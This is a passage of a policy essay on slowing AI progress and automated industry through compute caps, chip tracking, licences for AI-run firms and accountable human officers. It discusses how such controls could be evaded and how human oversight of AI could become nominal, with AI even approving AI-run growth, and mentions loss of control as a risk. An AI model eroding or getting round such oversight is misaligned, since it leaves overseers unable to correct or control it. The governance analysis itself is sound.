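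Verification would cost little by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first round of monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that transparency would then add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, puts this year's worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion, so the extra cost would be roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Verification would still be affordable if the true cost were several times higher.

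As a security measure, Plan A would give data centres connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. This suits research much better than industry. The weights of the largest openly available models total about one terabyte, according to Barnett. If sending them had to take 20 years, a data centre could transmit only about 13 kilobits a second, enough text for a few dozen readers. A model 100 times as large would allow a connection 100 times as fast, which is still too slow for a high-definition video stream. Researchers could work inside such a data centre, but it could not direct a large fleet of robots elsewhere. Data centres that did so would need faster connections, which would make their models easier to steal.

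### Three uses that need different limits

| Use | Chips it needs | A limit that could fit | How firms might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10,000 to 100,000 working together | A ceiling on the calculations in one training run | Better methods that need fewer calculations |
| Research inside AI companies | About ten times the computing of final training runs, spread over many jobs | A yearly cap and tax on each company | Reporting research as customer service |
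| Running the AI that operates firms and robots | As few as one small cluster | A tax on use, or permits for the firms and robots themselves | Running a copy on their own chips |

Regulators could probably distinguish training models from running them, because training ties many chips together for weeks. Research is harder to isolate now that AI does so much of it. When a company asks a thousand copies of its model to write code for the next one, the chips do the same kind of work as when they serve customers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures on the share of its research completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

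Kokotajlo proposes that the United States require AI companies to spend 80% of their computing budget on customers and 20% on research and training. He estimates that the research share is now around half and that the rule might slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. An inspector would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing. Kokotajlo called this an idea "off the top of my head" and had not worked out the details.

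Cutting research's share of a company's computing from 50% to 20% would initially reduce research computing by 60%. Research computing would return to its original level once the company's total computing had grown 2.5-fold, which would take about 16 months if computing doubled every year, or eight months at Plan A's ceiling of fourfold growth a year. The rule would also immediately give customers 60% more computing, which would probably lower prices. Some of those customers would be running factories, so an 80/20 split would slow the development of better AI while making existing AI cheaper to use in industry.

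### A cap and a rising tax

In June 2026 the blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposed a more elaborate set of limits, to use if AI became dangerous or moved too fast for society to adapt. Each company would have a yearly cap on the computing it could use for research. Below that cap, it would pay a tax that rose with each additional unit, starting at a level of use high enough to spare small companies. Another cap would limit any single training run, so that a company could not use its whole research allowance on one enormous model. A company could get a higher research cap by making an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress.

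Much as Weitzman's reasoning would suggest, the cap is for dangers that might appear suddenly once AI reaches a certain ability, such as losing control of it, while the tax is for harms that probably grow more gradually, such as disruption to society. Unlike Plan A, felipecalerof does not favour permit trading, because a calculation at a leading AI company may be far more dangerous than one at a startup, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.

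A separate tax would apply to the use of AI, at higher rates for more capable models. Its purpose is to slow job losses, on the assumption that the most capable AI is the most likely to replace workers instead of helping them. A flat tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, would fall equally on a weak model that helps a nurse with paperwork and a strong one that replaces the whole office staff. A flat tax would also do little about dangers that come from a model's capabilities, since one very capable model can be dangerous even if few people use it.

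According to felipecalerof, data-centre bans are too blunt because they restrict customers as much as research, and would hold back harmless uses and specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This objection is weaker if the aim is to slow automated industry, because the government then also wants to restrict the use of AI to run factories.

The proposal also rejects six-month pauses in training, because chips and methods would keep improving during the pause. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. After six months, the same chips could therefore accomplish 1.7 to eight times as much as before. Progress would jump when the pause ended, and society might have no more time to prepare when it mattered. A cap that rises slowly over years would reduce the jump by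 letting some of that progress happen gradually.

A research cap has its own loopholes, most of which felipecalerof acknowledges. A company could split itself in two to get two allowances, so regulators would have to add up the computing of related firms. It could also call research "inference", the industry's word for running a finished model. Regulators could estimate research use by subtracting customer use from all the computing the company owns, but they would need honest customer figures. A very large training run would be harder to disguise, which is another reason for the separate cap on training. The research cap would also bind only the leaders, so rivals could catch up, and companies would keep learning from each other's published work.

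The estimate that research uses ten times as much computing as final training runs comes mainly from one company in one year, so a cap based on it might be far too high or too low.

The tax on use faces a bigger problem, because if it were too high, firms would run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. It would also be difficult to measure a model's capability, which determines the tax rate.

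Even a tax that firms could not avoid might hardly affect the use of robots. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and can run 16 robots, each replacing $30 an hour of labour. Computing then costs 12.5 cents an hour per robot, and a tax of ten times the price would add only $1.25. If Binder's estimate were 100 times too optimistic, computing would cost $12.50 an hour per robot, and a tax that doubled this cost would remove most of the saving. Regulators would need to measure how much computing robots use before choosing a sensible rate.

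### Pacing automated research

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, worry about AI research that speeds itself up. Better AI does more research, which produces still better AI, but new ideas also get harder to find. Economists express the balance between these effects as a number called r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Past data from three branches of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide margins of error. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months.

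A limit on chips could matter a great deal because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage may hold them back. The limited data available suggest that better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion if small experiments are good enough, but not if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues describe this evidence as mixed. Even if the experiments were tiny, a cap on all research computing would limit the number of AI systems doing research, since they also need chips to run on. Better methods would loosen that limit over time.

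Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast that research is progressing and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. A cap on capability would target the danger more directly than a cap on chips. It would also be harder to verify, because chips are physical objects, while capability is measured by tests, and a company could lower its score by withholding its best model. A government could also abuse the power to pause research by slowing every company except one it favours.

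### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window*, which Barnett published in August 2026, examines how all these controls could stop working. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, starts from a plan that bans training above a certain size, gathers large groups of chips into monitored data centres and tracks every new chip. The plan would fail if too many chips ended up in unknown places. Smuggling could cause this, and so could ordinary sales to many small buyers. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let rivals into military data centres.

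Distributed training would make small sites more dangerous because it lets developers train one model on groups of chips in different places, and each group could be small enough to escape the rules. Leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on how to do this efficiently. Officials could respond by lowering the size at which monitoring begins, though inspectors would then have to visit many more buildings. They could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, and internet providers could look for suspicious traffic.

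Better training methods would also reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. If that number fell by a factor of three to 60 each year, the range Barnett gives, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take only 100 chips after 20 months to a little over six years. A rule that exempted clusters of 100 chips would then no longer prevent anyone from training that model, even if no chips had been smuggled. Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse and would restrict research that advances it.

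*The Closing Window* and Plan A conflict over publishing research methods. Plan A would require companies to publish theirs, so that outsiders could check for hidden dangers and no company or country could build up a secret lead. But this would also help a hidden project get more out of its few chips. Plan A's own researchers accept that such deals become impossible once a dangerous model can be trained on a university laboratory's equipment. They hope to finish the work before then, whereas Barnett would try to delay that point.

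Barnett thinks that training a dangerous model at all is another step governments could not reverse. Ordinary training already leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that all of them have been deleted. Because no one can say in advance where the point of no return lies, Barnett recommends acting now to track chips, keep their manufacture concentrated and develop monitoring equipment. None of these measures would stop AI development, and each would also be useful for milder rules, so the case for them doesn't depend on accepting Barnett's view of how dangerous AI will become.

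### Factories that already have capable AI

Most of these proposals aim to control the creation of more powerful AI. They would matter mostly by delaying the arrival of AI that could run factories. Once companies had such AI, these proposals, like Nardo's target for training runs, would do little to slow an industrial explosion.

Factories would also need few chips. On Binder's central assumption, a plant with 1,000 robots could run on about 63 H100s, or eight servers. The servers would cost $2.5 million, compared with $30 million for the robots at Binder's price. If a law exempted clusters of 16 chips or fewer, a company could put an exempt cluster in every workshop, and each could direct up to about 250 robots.

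Plan A's chip cap would not hold back its robots, because it allows far more computing than they would need. A cap low enough to hold them back would leave very little computing for hospitals, offices and laboratories, unless the government also decided who could use the chips for what.

Governments have more control when factories rent their AI. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, a model made by Anthropic, because it feared people would use the model for hacking and terrorism. It lifted the ban after Anthropic promised more safeguards, according to Astral Codex Ten. The ban worked because customers reached the model through one company. The government could not have done the same to a firm running an open-weight model on its own servers. Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, but it would not try to track down older ones, and an older model might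 be good enough to operate a warehouse or a machine shop.

To slow those factories by controlling their chips, a government would have to register small clusters as well as large ones and check what each was running. Barnett thinks controlling the use of a finished model is substantially harder than restricting training. Control would be easier inside Plan A's special economic zones, where inspectors could count servers at the gate. Outside the zones, inspectors trying to find an unlicensed factory would do better to look for robots than for servers, because eight servers are much easier to hide than a thousand robots.

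## Licences for firms run by AI

Robots and servers belong to companies, so a government could also restrict automated industry by licensing the companies that run it. No country yet requires a licence for autonomous firms. In the United States, software may already be able to run a company with no human owners or managers, and lawmakers disagree about whether to ban such companies or attract them.

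### A company with no people in it

An American corporation needs human directors. Delaware, for example, requires every board member to be a natural person, as Fagan (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its owners, called members, can write almost any rules they like into a contract called the operating agreement.

Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) argued that this flexibility would let software run an LLC alone. A founder creates the company and signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow a particular program's decisions. The founder then transfers the necessary machines and intellectual property to the company, and leaves. The company can still own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer, all under the control of a program that has no legal rights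 itself.

Under the model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The 90-day rule is not on the law's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so Bayern concludes that a founder could override it in the agreement. The main critic is Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern's reply, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the objection is that courts would not let a company continue once its last member had left. Bayern answers that lawyers once saw the one-person company as a loophole too. Fagan thinks existing law probably prohibits companies with no humans behind them, at least beyond the 90 days.

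The dispute may matter less than it seems, because Bayern describes two ways around it. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the company could keep human members who have no power. Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously.

Few investors would give away a robot factory, so factories owned by companies with no human members are probably a minor problem. Human owners seem more likely to collect the profits and leave every decision to software. A law that only required each company to have a human member would not prevent this.

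### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) treated Bayern's idea as a threat to humanity. A company gives software an identity under which it can trade, own things and hide that it is software. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program.

LoPucki thought the law needed four changes: direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on software controlling companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and a system for tracing money across borders in real time. LoPucki doubted that governments would make these changes soon enough, because they compete to sell company registrations and a government that adds restrictions loses customers.

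LoPucki cited an estimate that a disclosure bill before Congress had a 1% chance of passing. Congress did pass a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States, so the practical result was roughly what LoPucki expected.

In 2014, Bayern suggested a scheme close to a simple licence, in which a state could recognise companies run by software if they paid a yearly fee, accepted legal papers electronically and obeyed court judgments.

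### Why directors might stop checking

Human directors do not guarantee human control either. Fagan describes a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes. At first, the directors might need human specialists to check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, Fagan argues, the directors could probably meet their legal duties just by making sure it stays better, much as an accountant can use a calculator without checking its sums by hand.

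This argument is persuasive for tasks with a right answer. But a factory's software might also decide how fast to expand and which risks to take, and software that runs a factory well may still make choices that are bad for the neighbours. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so they have little reason to keep checking the software for everyone else's benefit if doing so becomes unprofitable. A licence could require human review even then.

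### Bans and invitations

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and at least nine states have passed or considered such laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's legislature sent one to the governor in April, AI Law Wiki (2026) reports.

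A law that only denies personhood to AI would probably not stop Bayern's method, because the LLC is the legal person and the software that runs it doesn't need to be one. Utah's law, as Fox News describes it, stops courts and government bodies from recognising AI as a person, but a founder using Bayern's method would not ask for that recognition.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* goes further and would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. It would also let courts hold a parent company responsible if it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying for harm caused by AI. A human manager who approved everything the software recommended would still comply with the ban, though perhaps not with the bill's separate requirement of "proper oversight". The bill was in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio General Assembly.

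Argentina's government wants to attract such companies, and in May 2026 it published a draft law that would create a "non-human corporation", for which human shareholders would be optional. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that even the most autonomous version needs a human representative to sign certain documents and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. President Javier Milei argues that regulators could deal more easily with a named company than with stray software. That is true if the company can pay for the harm it does, or if someone can stop the company. The measure was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quoted experts who called it a leap into the void.

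Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, has the most detailed plan. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent manages day to day. A committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which companies to admit. Each company would have to hold enough capital, log its activities and tell its business partners that it was part of a test. Officials could suspend a company, revoke its authorisation or ask a court to dissolve it. The programme would end after 30 months. Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects legislators to receive the bill in 2027.

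Delaware's plan has many features of a licence, but it is voluntary. A company would join to protect its owner from liability, although Jenkins (2026) reports that the legal scholar Ann Lipton doubts the protection would work. Applicants could also ask for exemptions from any Delaware regulation. A firm that wanted neither benefit could continue as an ordinary LLC. The plan excludes banking but apparently not heavy industry. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether such a company could run a small nuclear power plant, the lawyer who drafted the bill did not rule it out, though he doubted anyone would try.

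### Who would need a licence

A licence meant to control automated industry would have to be compulsory, so the law would need to define which firms it covered. The definition could depend on a firm's autonomy, its size and what its machines can do.

Regulators could measure a firm's autonomy, which is hard to judge from an organisation chart, by comparing the hours worked by machines and by people. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives a world average of 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. Even if those robots never stopped, people would work about 13 hours for each robot hour. A plant with 1,000 robots running around the clock and five full-time employees would have 876 robot hours for each human hour. If licences were required above ten robot hours per human hour, the automated plant would need one, but almost none of today's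 factories would.

A firm could get below the threshold by hiring people it didn't need. The plant with 1,000 robots would need about 438 employees, who would cost $26 million a year at $30 an hour. That is a tenth of what the robots' labour would be worth at the same wage, so some firms would do it. The law could catch these firms with a size test, which would require a licence for any firm with more than a certain number of robots or a certain amount of motor power, however many people it employed.

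The capability test could look for dangerous combinations. RAND suggested in September 2025 that governments restrict combinations of robot capabilities. For industrial growth, the combination to watch is probably the ability to make machines and to work without people. Unlike a bakery with no staff, a machine shop with no staff could make many of the parts for another like itself. The size threshold could therefore be much lower for firms that make robots, machine tools or their components. This stricter rule would affect few firms, because robot-making is a small share of output even in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

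Liu proposes a trigger based on change over time. In a warehouse example, officials would begin a review if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while human hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu says these numbers are illustrative, and wants reviews to lead to retraining or worker protection rather than to block robots. The trigger would suit existing warehouses but would miss a new plant that never had workers. It would also need frequent reports, because robot hours that doubled every year would rise by 20% in little more than three months.

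### What the licence would require

An applicant would have to describe the operation it wanted officials to approve. Liu's reporting scheme covers much of this information: the robots and the version of the AI model that runs them, the companies that supplied and installed them, the site, the tasks and the operating hours. A licence application could also name the firm's real owners and its accountable officer, and estimate the worst damage the plant could do.

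If a licence named the model version, a software update could make the plant far more capable overnight without changing anything an inspector could see, a problem that ordinary factory permits rarely have. Requiring approval for every update would be impractical if updates came weekly. Regulators could instead accept notice of small updates and require new tests when a firm switched to a different model.

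The firm would also need insurance or capital to pay for accidents, and the required amount would have to rise as the firm grew. A firm with 100 robots and $10 million of cover would have $100,000 per robot. If the number of robots doubled every year and the cover stayed the same, that would fall to about $3,100 after five years. An insurer that might have to pay would also have a reason to inspect the plant. But no policy would cover a disaster larger than the insurer could afford, so regulators could not rely on insurance for the worst risks.

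After approval, the firm would send regular reports. Liu recommends records taken directly from the machines that outsiders can audit, because companies may manipulate the figures. Ohio's bill would require prompt notice of any incident that caused death, serious injury or major property damage. Monthly reports would seem a sensible minimum for an industry that doubled every year, since it would grow by about 6% between reports.

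### Approval before each expansion

A one-time licence would control which firms enter the industry but not how fast they grow. To slow growth, the licence would have to state a maximum size and require a new application before the firm exceeded it. If the firm had to apply before every 25% increase, a firm that doubled in size every year would apply about three times a year. If it had to apply only before each doubling, it would apply once a year, but each decision would cover a much larger increase.

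The workload could then overwhelm the regulator. Suppose an agency starts with 100 applications a year and ten reviewers, who each work 1,800 hours a year. Every year, applications double and the staff grows by 10%.

| Year | Applications | Reviewers | Applications per reviewer | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 10 | 180 |
| 1 | 200 | 11 | 18 | 99 |
| 2 | 400 | 12 | 33 | 54 |
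| 3 | 800 | 13 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 15 | 109 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 16 | 199 | 9 |

After five years, each reviewer has about 20 times as many applications. A review that once took more than a month of full-time work has to fit into little more than a day.

The agency could avoid this for a while by charging each applicant the full cost of its review. It would need 320 reviewers after five years, a modest number for a national regulator, but more than 10,000 after ten years and about 330,000 after 15. Higher fees could therefore work for perhaps a decade, provided the agency could find and train enough people. The workload would grow more slowly if plants got bigger instead of more numerous, although each review would then be harder.

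Regulators could also use AI to read the applications. That would help with routine checks, but Fagan's argument about directors applies equally to regulators. Once the AI was better than human reviewers at finding faults, the reviewers would have little reason to read the applications themselves, and AI would be approving the growth of firms run by AI.

The law should also specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If applications succeeded automatically after 90 days, an overloaded agency would approve almost all of them. If firms had to wait, the number of reviewers would limit the industry's growth. With 16 reviewers who each handled ten applications properly, the agency could decide about 160 of the 3,200 applications in the fifth year. The licence would then work as a growth cap that Congress or a ministry in effect set through the agency's budget, perhaps without meaning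 to. It would be more honest to choose the total openly and auction the licences.

### Examiners on site

Reports and applications contain only what a firm has chosen to write down, so a regulator could also place its own staff inside the largest firms, as bank supervisors do.

Anthropic has tried something similar voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The arrangement shows that a leading AI company can give outside evaluators this access and keep operating. It is weaker evidence about firms that don't want oversight, since Anthropic chose to take part and METR has no legal power to stop anything it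 finds.

A licence could give resident examiners that power, or at least a direct way to reach someone who has it. Examiners could also notice an expansion within days instead of waiting for the next report. In an automated plant, they might be almost the only people in the building. They would need engineering skills and access to the software's records.

Assigning six examiners to each of 1,000 firms would require 6,000 people, and that number would double if the number of firms did. Regulators would probably have to reserve examiners for the biggest firms and for those that make machines. They would also have to rotate examiners between firms regularly, because people who spend years inside a company can come to see its problems the way its managers do.

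### Taking a licence away

Officials may hesitate to act against a firm if their only option is to close it, so they need milder penalties. They could first cap the firm at its current size, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo, then suspend particular activities, and revoke the licence only if the firm did not improve.

Revocation has a weakness specific to automated industry. When a court dissolves a company, its robots still exist, and the liquidator will usually want to sell them. If another licensed firm bought them all, the industry would be as large as before. The buyer should therefore need approval for the expansion, like any other firm that wants to expand.

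Officials might be unable to find an owner for some firms. For untraceable AI systems, Fagan suggests giving ownership to the first person who takes control, with a bounty if the system is worth too little to attract anyone. This would give people a reason to look for abandoned software. But the same rule could give a factory's dangerous equipment to whoever arrived first, so the government would do better to pay the finder and keep the factory closed until it had a licensed owner.

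### Registering somewhere easier

A company can generally register in one place, operate in another, and still be governed by the company law of the first. Bayern therefore thinks one permissive state would be enough to let companies run by software operate throughout the United States. LoPucki thinks competition between jurisdictions for registrations will eventually remove almost every restriction on such companies.

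Delaware's finances give it a reason to compete. Companies pay the state more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. In 2004 the share was 27%, by LoPucki's figures. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told a meeting in June 2026 that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's revenues.

A licence could avoid most of this competition by applying to the factory instead of the company's registration. Liu recommends tying duties mainly to where a firm uses its robots and to market access. A Delaware company that builds a factory in Texas already has to follow Texas's rules on land and pollution, and a robot licence could work the same way. LoPucki's warning is more worrying for a company that only trades online, because it has no factory to inspect.

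Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if the United States offers companies run by AI no legal home, they will move abroad and onto anonymous networks. This argument too is more convincing for software than for factories. A factory can move to another country, but it has to take its machines, power supply and suppliers with it.

A firm could also own no plants and have its software order robots and parts from hundreds of ordinary contractors, each too small to need a licence. Regulators would see the growth only if they also counted the firm's orders.

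### Owners in name only

People who want to hide their control of a company from officials can hire someone to stand in for them. LoPucki describes a test in which the researcher J. C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company without certified proof of identity. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 17 were willing. Sharman formed one company in Nevada with a stand-in director and stand-in shareholders. It opened an account at one of the five largest American banks with a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. The test is more than 15 years old, and some countries have tightened their rules since.

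Argentina's promoter could also be a stand-in, and unlimited liability offers little protection if the promoter has no money. A licence based on robot hours and plant size would apply whoever owned the firm, and insurance would pay even if the promoter couldn't. Stand-ins would still make it hard to find the person who gave the software its instructions, or to tell whether two firms had the same owner.

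### Splitting the firm

If firms with fewer than 100 robots needed no licence, a company could divide 1,000 robots among 11 subsidiaries, none of which would need one. Fagan expects companies to separate the parts of their business that software can run by fixed rules, so some would split up even if there were no licence to avoid. LoPucki notes that software in charge of one company could also create others.

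The usual answer is to count all companies under common control as one. Bayern's pairs of LLCs would make that difficult, because each pair owns itself and has no human owner linking it to the others. Regulators could instead look for physical and technical links, such as a shared site, power connection or software operator. Liu proposes a review when one platform controls more than half of the automated work in a regional market, regardless of who owns the warehouses. A similar rule could count together all the plants that one operator's AI directs. But it would also include independent small firms that rent the same service, so it would work better as a reason to investigate than as proof that they are one firm.

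### Capture by the firms already inside

Companies that have a licence benefit when others can't get one. They know the most about the technology, so regulators will ask for their advice, and they can recommend rules that only a large firm can afford. An application that costs $1 million to prepare would take 10% of the budget of a firm with $10 million to spend, but 0.01% for a firm with $10 billion. Liu would scale the costs to the size and risk of the deployment, which would help small firms but give large ones another reason to split up.

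Delaware's plan shows how early conflicts of interest can arise. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that one of the proposal's two writers would help run the programme, while the other founded Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing it. Both roles are public, and a state that knows little about AI needs outside expertise. But the official helping to run the programme would also sit on the committee that admits companies, and the state would collect fees from those it admitted.

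A licensing agency could reduce the conflict by charging for every application, successful or not, and by barring reviewers from working for applicants for a few years after they leave the agency. It could also publish its reasons for each decision, so that rejected firms could show when the agency had treated a larger rival more leniently. These measures would not stop licensed firms from lobbying the legislature. LoPucki adds that American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, and that companies run by software would probably have it too.

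## Human officers with real authority

A licence could require each automated firm to name an accountable officer with the power to refuse or stop the firm's actions. A firm can easily find someone to sign the form, but giving that person control of a plant whose software makes thousands of decisions a day is much harder. No existing law gives an officer that control.

### What an officer needs

| Part of real authority | How a regulator could check it | How a firm could undermine it |
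|---|---|---|
| Information | Confirm that the officer can read the machines' own logs and sensors | Supply only summaries written by the plant's AI |
| Time | Compare working hours with the number of decisions to review | Add decisions without adding officers |
| Competence | Plant known errors and count how many the officer finds | Hire someone who doesn't understand the process |
| Power to refuse or stop | Hold drills in which the officer halts production alone | Require a manager's consent first |
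| Protection from dismissal | Require the regulator's approval before the firm removes the officer | Cut the officer's bonus instead |
| Personal liability | Fine the officer, and forbid the firm to pay | Raise the officer's salary to cover the fine |

An officer who lacks the power to stop the plant, independent information about it, or job protection may be unable to use the other two. Someone who can stop the plant but sees only the AI's summaries won't know when to stop it. Someone who spots a problem but could lose the job for raising it will often keep quiet.

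Holding people liable for what they cannot control is particularly unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. The operator instead protects the technology's reputation, by absorbing the blame. One of the paper's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had been acting on misleading information.

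### Directors and senior managers

Company law requires very little human involvement, since the Delaware Code says directors must be human but allows a board to have only one. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) explains that Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. Software is neither an officer nor an employee, so a director who followed an AI's advice directly might lose some of that protection. The director might regain it if an employee forwarded the same advice under their own name.

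A British company needs only one human director, and its other directors can be companies. Parliament passed a rule in 2015 that would require all directors to be human, with some exceptions, but the government has not brought it into force, according to Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors*. Courts in both countries can enforce directors' other duties. But the rules on human directors only require a human to hold the position, so they would do little more than rule out some of the companies without human members described earlier.

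Britain's Senior Managers Regime is much closer to what automated industry would need. Regulators introduced it for banks in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, according to the Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). Each firm makes named people, approved by the regulator, responsible for its main activities. They must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area, so they are not automatically guilty when something goes wrong.

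Regulators have rarely punished anyone under these rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported that, of 30 investigations of senior managers it closed between 2022 and 2024, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. The fine against the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank was only regulators' third successful case against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*. At various times he had also done some or all of the work of the chief risk officer and chief financial officer. In 2025 the FCA fined another executive and barred them from senior roles for lacking integrity and withholding information, not for poor supervision.

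The regime covers about 80,000 senior managers, according to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses 'suspiciously' low*. The FCA's chief executive argues that the regime has raised standards without needing much aggressive enforcement. That may be true, since managers have a reason to be careful when they know who is responsible for what. But City AM quotes people in the industry who find it suspicious that firms report so few of their own bosses.

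The FCA's *Mills Review*, published in July 2026, considers how well the regime would work when firms use AI. It describes five levels of autonomy, from AI that a person uses as a tool to AI that acts within set boundaries while a person watches. According to the review, the regime is likely to work well at the first three levels. At the highest level, accountability would probably remain clear on paper but become harder to exercise, because firms would struggle to show that a human had meaningful control. Automated industry would operate at that level almost all the time.

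Britain is also loosening the regime. A bill introduced in May 2026 would let regulators accept notice of some appointments instead of approving them in advance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). This would save paperwork when a bank replaces one experienced manager with another, but an automated firm could use it to appoint someone who would never refuse anything.

### The rats in the warehouse

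American food and drug law goes further, because it can hold executives criminally liable for offences they knew nothing about. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Park testified that he had given responsibility for sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but admitted receiving an earlier letter about similar conditions in Philadelphia.

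The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in *United States v. Park*. Burger (1975) held that prosecutors had to prove only that Park had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An executive could still argue in their defence that they had been powerless to prevent it. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts.

Executives now face up to a year in prison for such an offence, but prosecutors seldom use the power. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (2022) found 13 prosecutions of drug and device executives since 2000, at six companies. All 13 were convicted, with jail terms of up to nine months. In all but three cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive was personally involved, which the law doesn't require. Only one of the 16 largest settlements with drug companies from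 2000 to 2015 led to charges of this kind. According to Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017), food executives seldom go to jail either, and the sentences of the DeCosters, who ran an egg company, surprised many in the industry.

Prosecutors may feel uneasy about punishing people who intended no harm. Wasserstein and Ellison (2022), in *No Walk in the Park*, argue that it is wrong to prosecute individuals who were unaware and uninvolved. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that discourages such prosecutions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *Is this the death knell of strict liability crimes* suggests the FDA may therefore reconsider which cases it sends to prosecutors.

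In an automated plant, an officer who had time to look at only one decision in 2,000 could truthfully claim the defence of powerlessness for the rest. A court that accepted this defence would leave the rule with little effect, and a court that rejected it would make the officer the scapegoat Elish describes.

A legislature could avoid this by making the offence signing for a plant too large or too fast to supervise, instead of missing a particular error. The officer would then be responsible for something they could control. This fits the reasoning in *Park*, which gives executives a duty to set up measures that prevent violations as well as to correct them.

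### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Of these governments, only the European Union has a law written specifically for people who supervise AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI must design it so that supervisors can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The firm using the system must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains.

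These duties do not apply yet, so nobody has been punished under them. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and medicine, but software that decides how fast a factory expands might not qualify as high-risk.

Article 14 covers information and the power to stop better than the other models do. It is weaker on time, because it sets no limit on how much one person may supervise. It also requires only that supervisors can "remain aware" of their tendency to trust the machine too much, and a person can be aware of a bias without overcoming it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of ways regulators could enforce the article, from using a checklist to measuring whether supervisors catch errors. Measurement costs more, but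 a firm could pass a checklist with an officer who had never found a fault.

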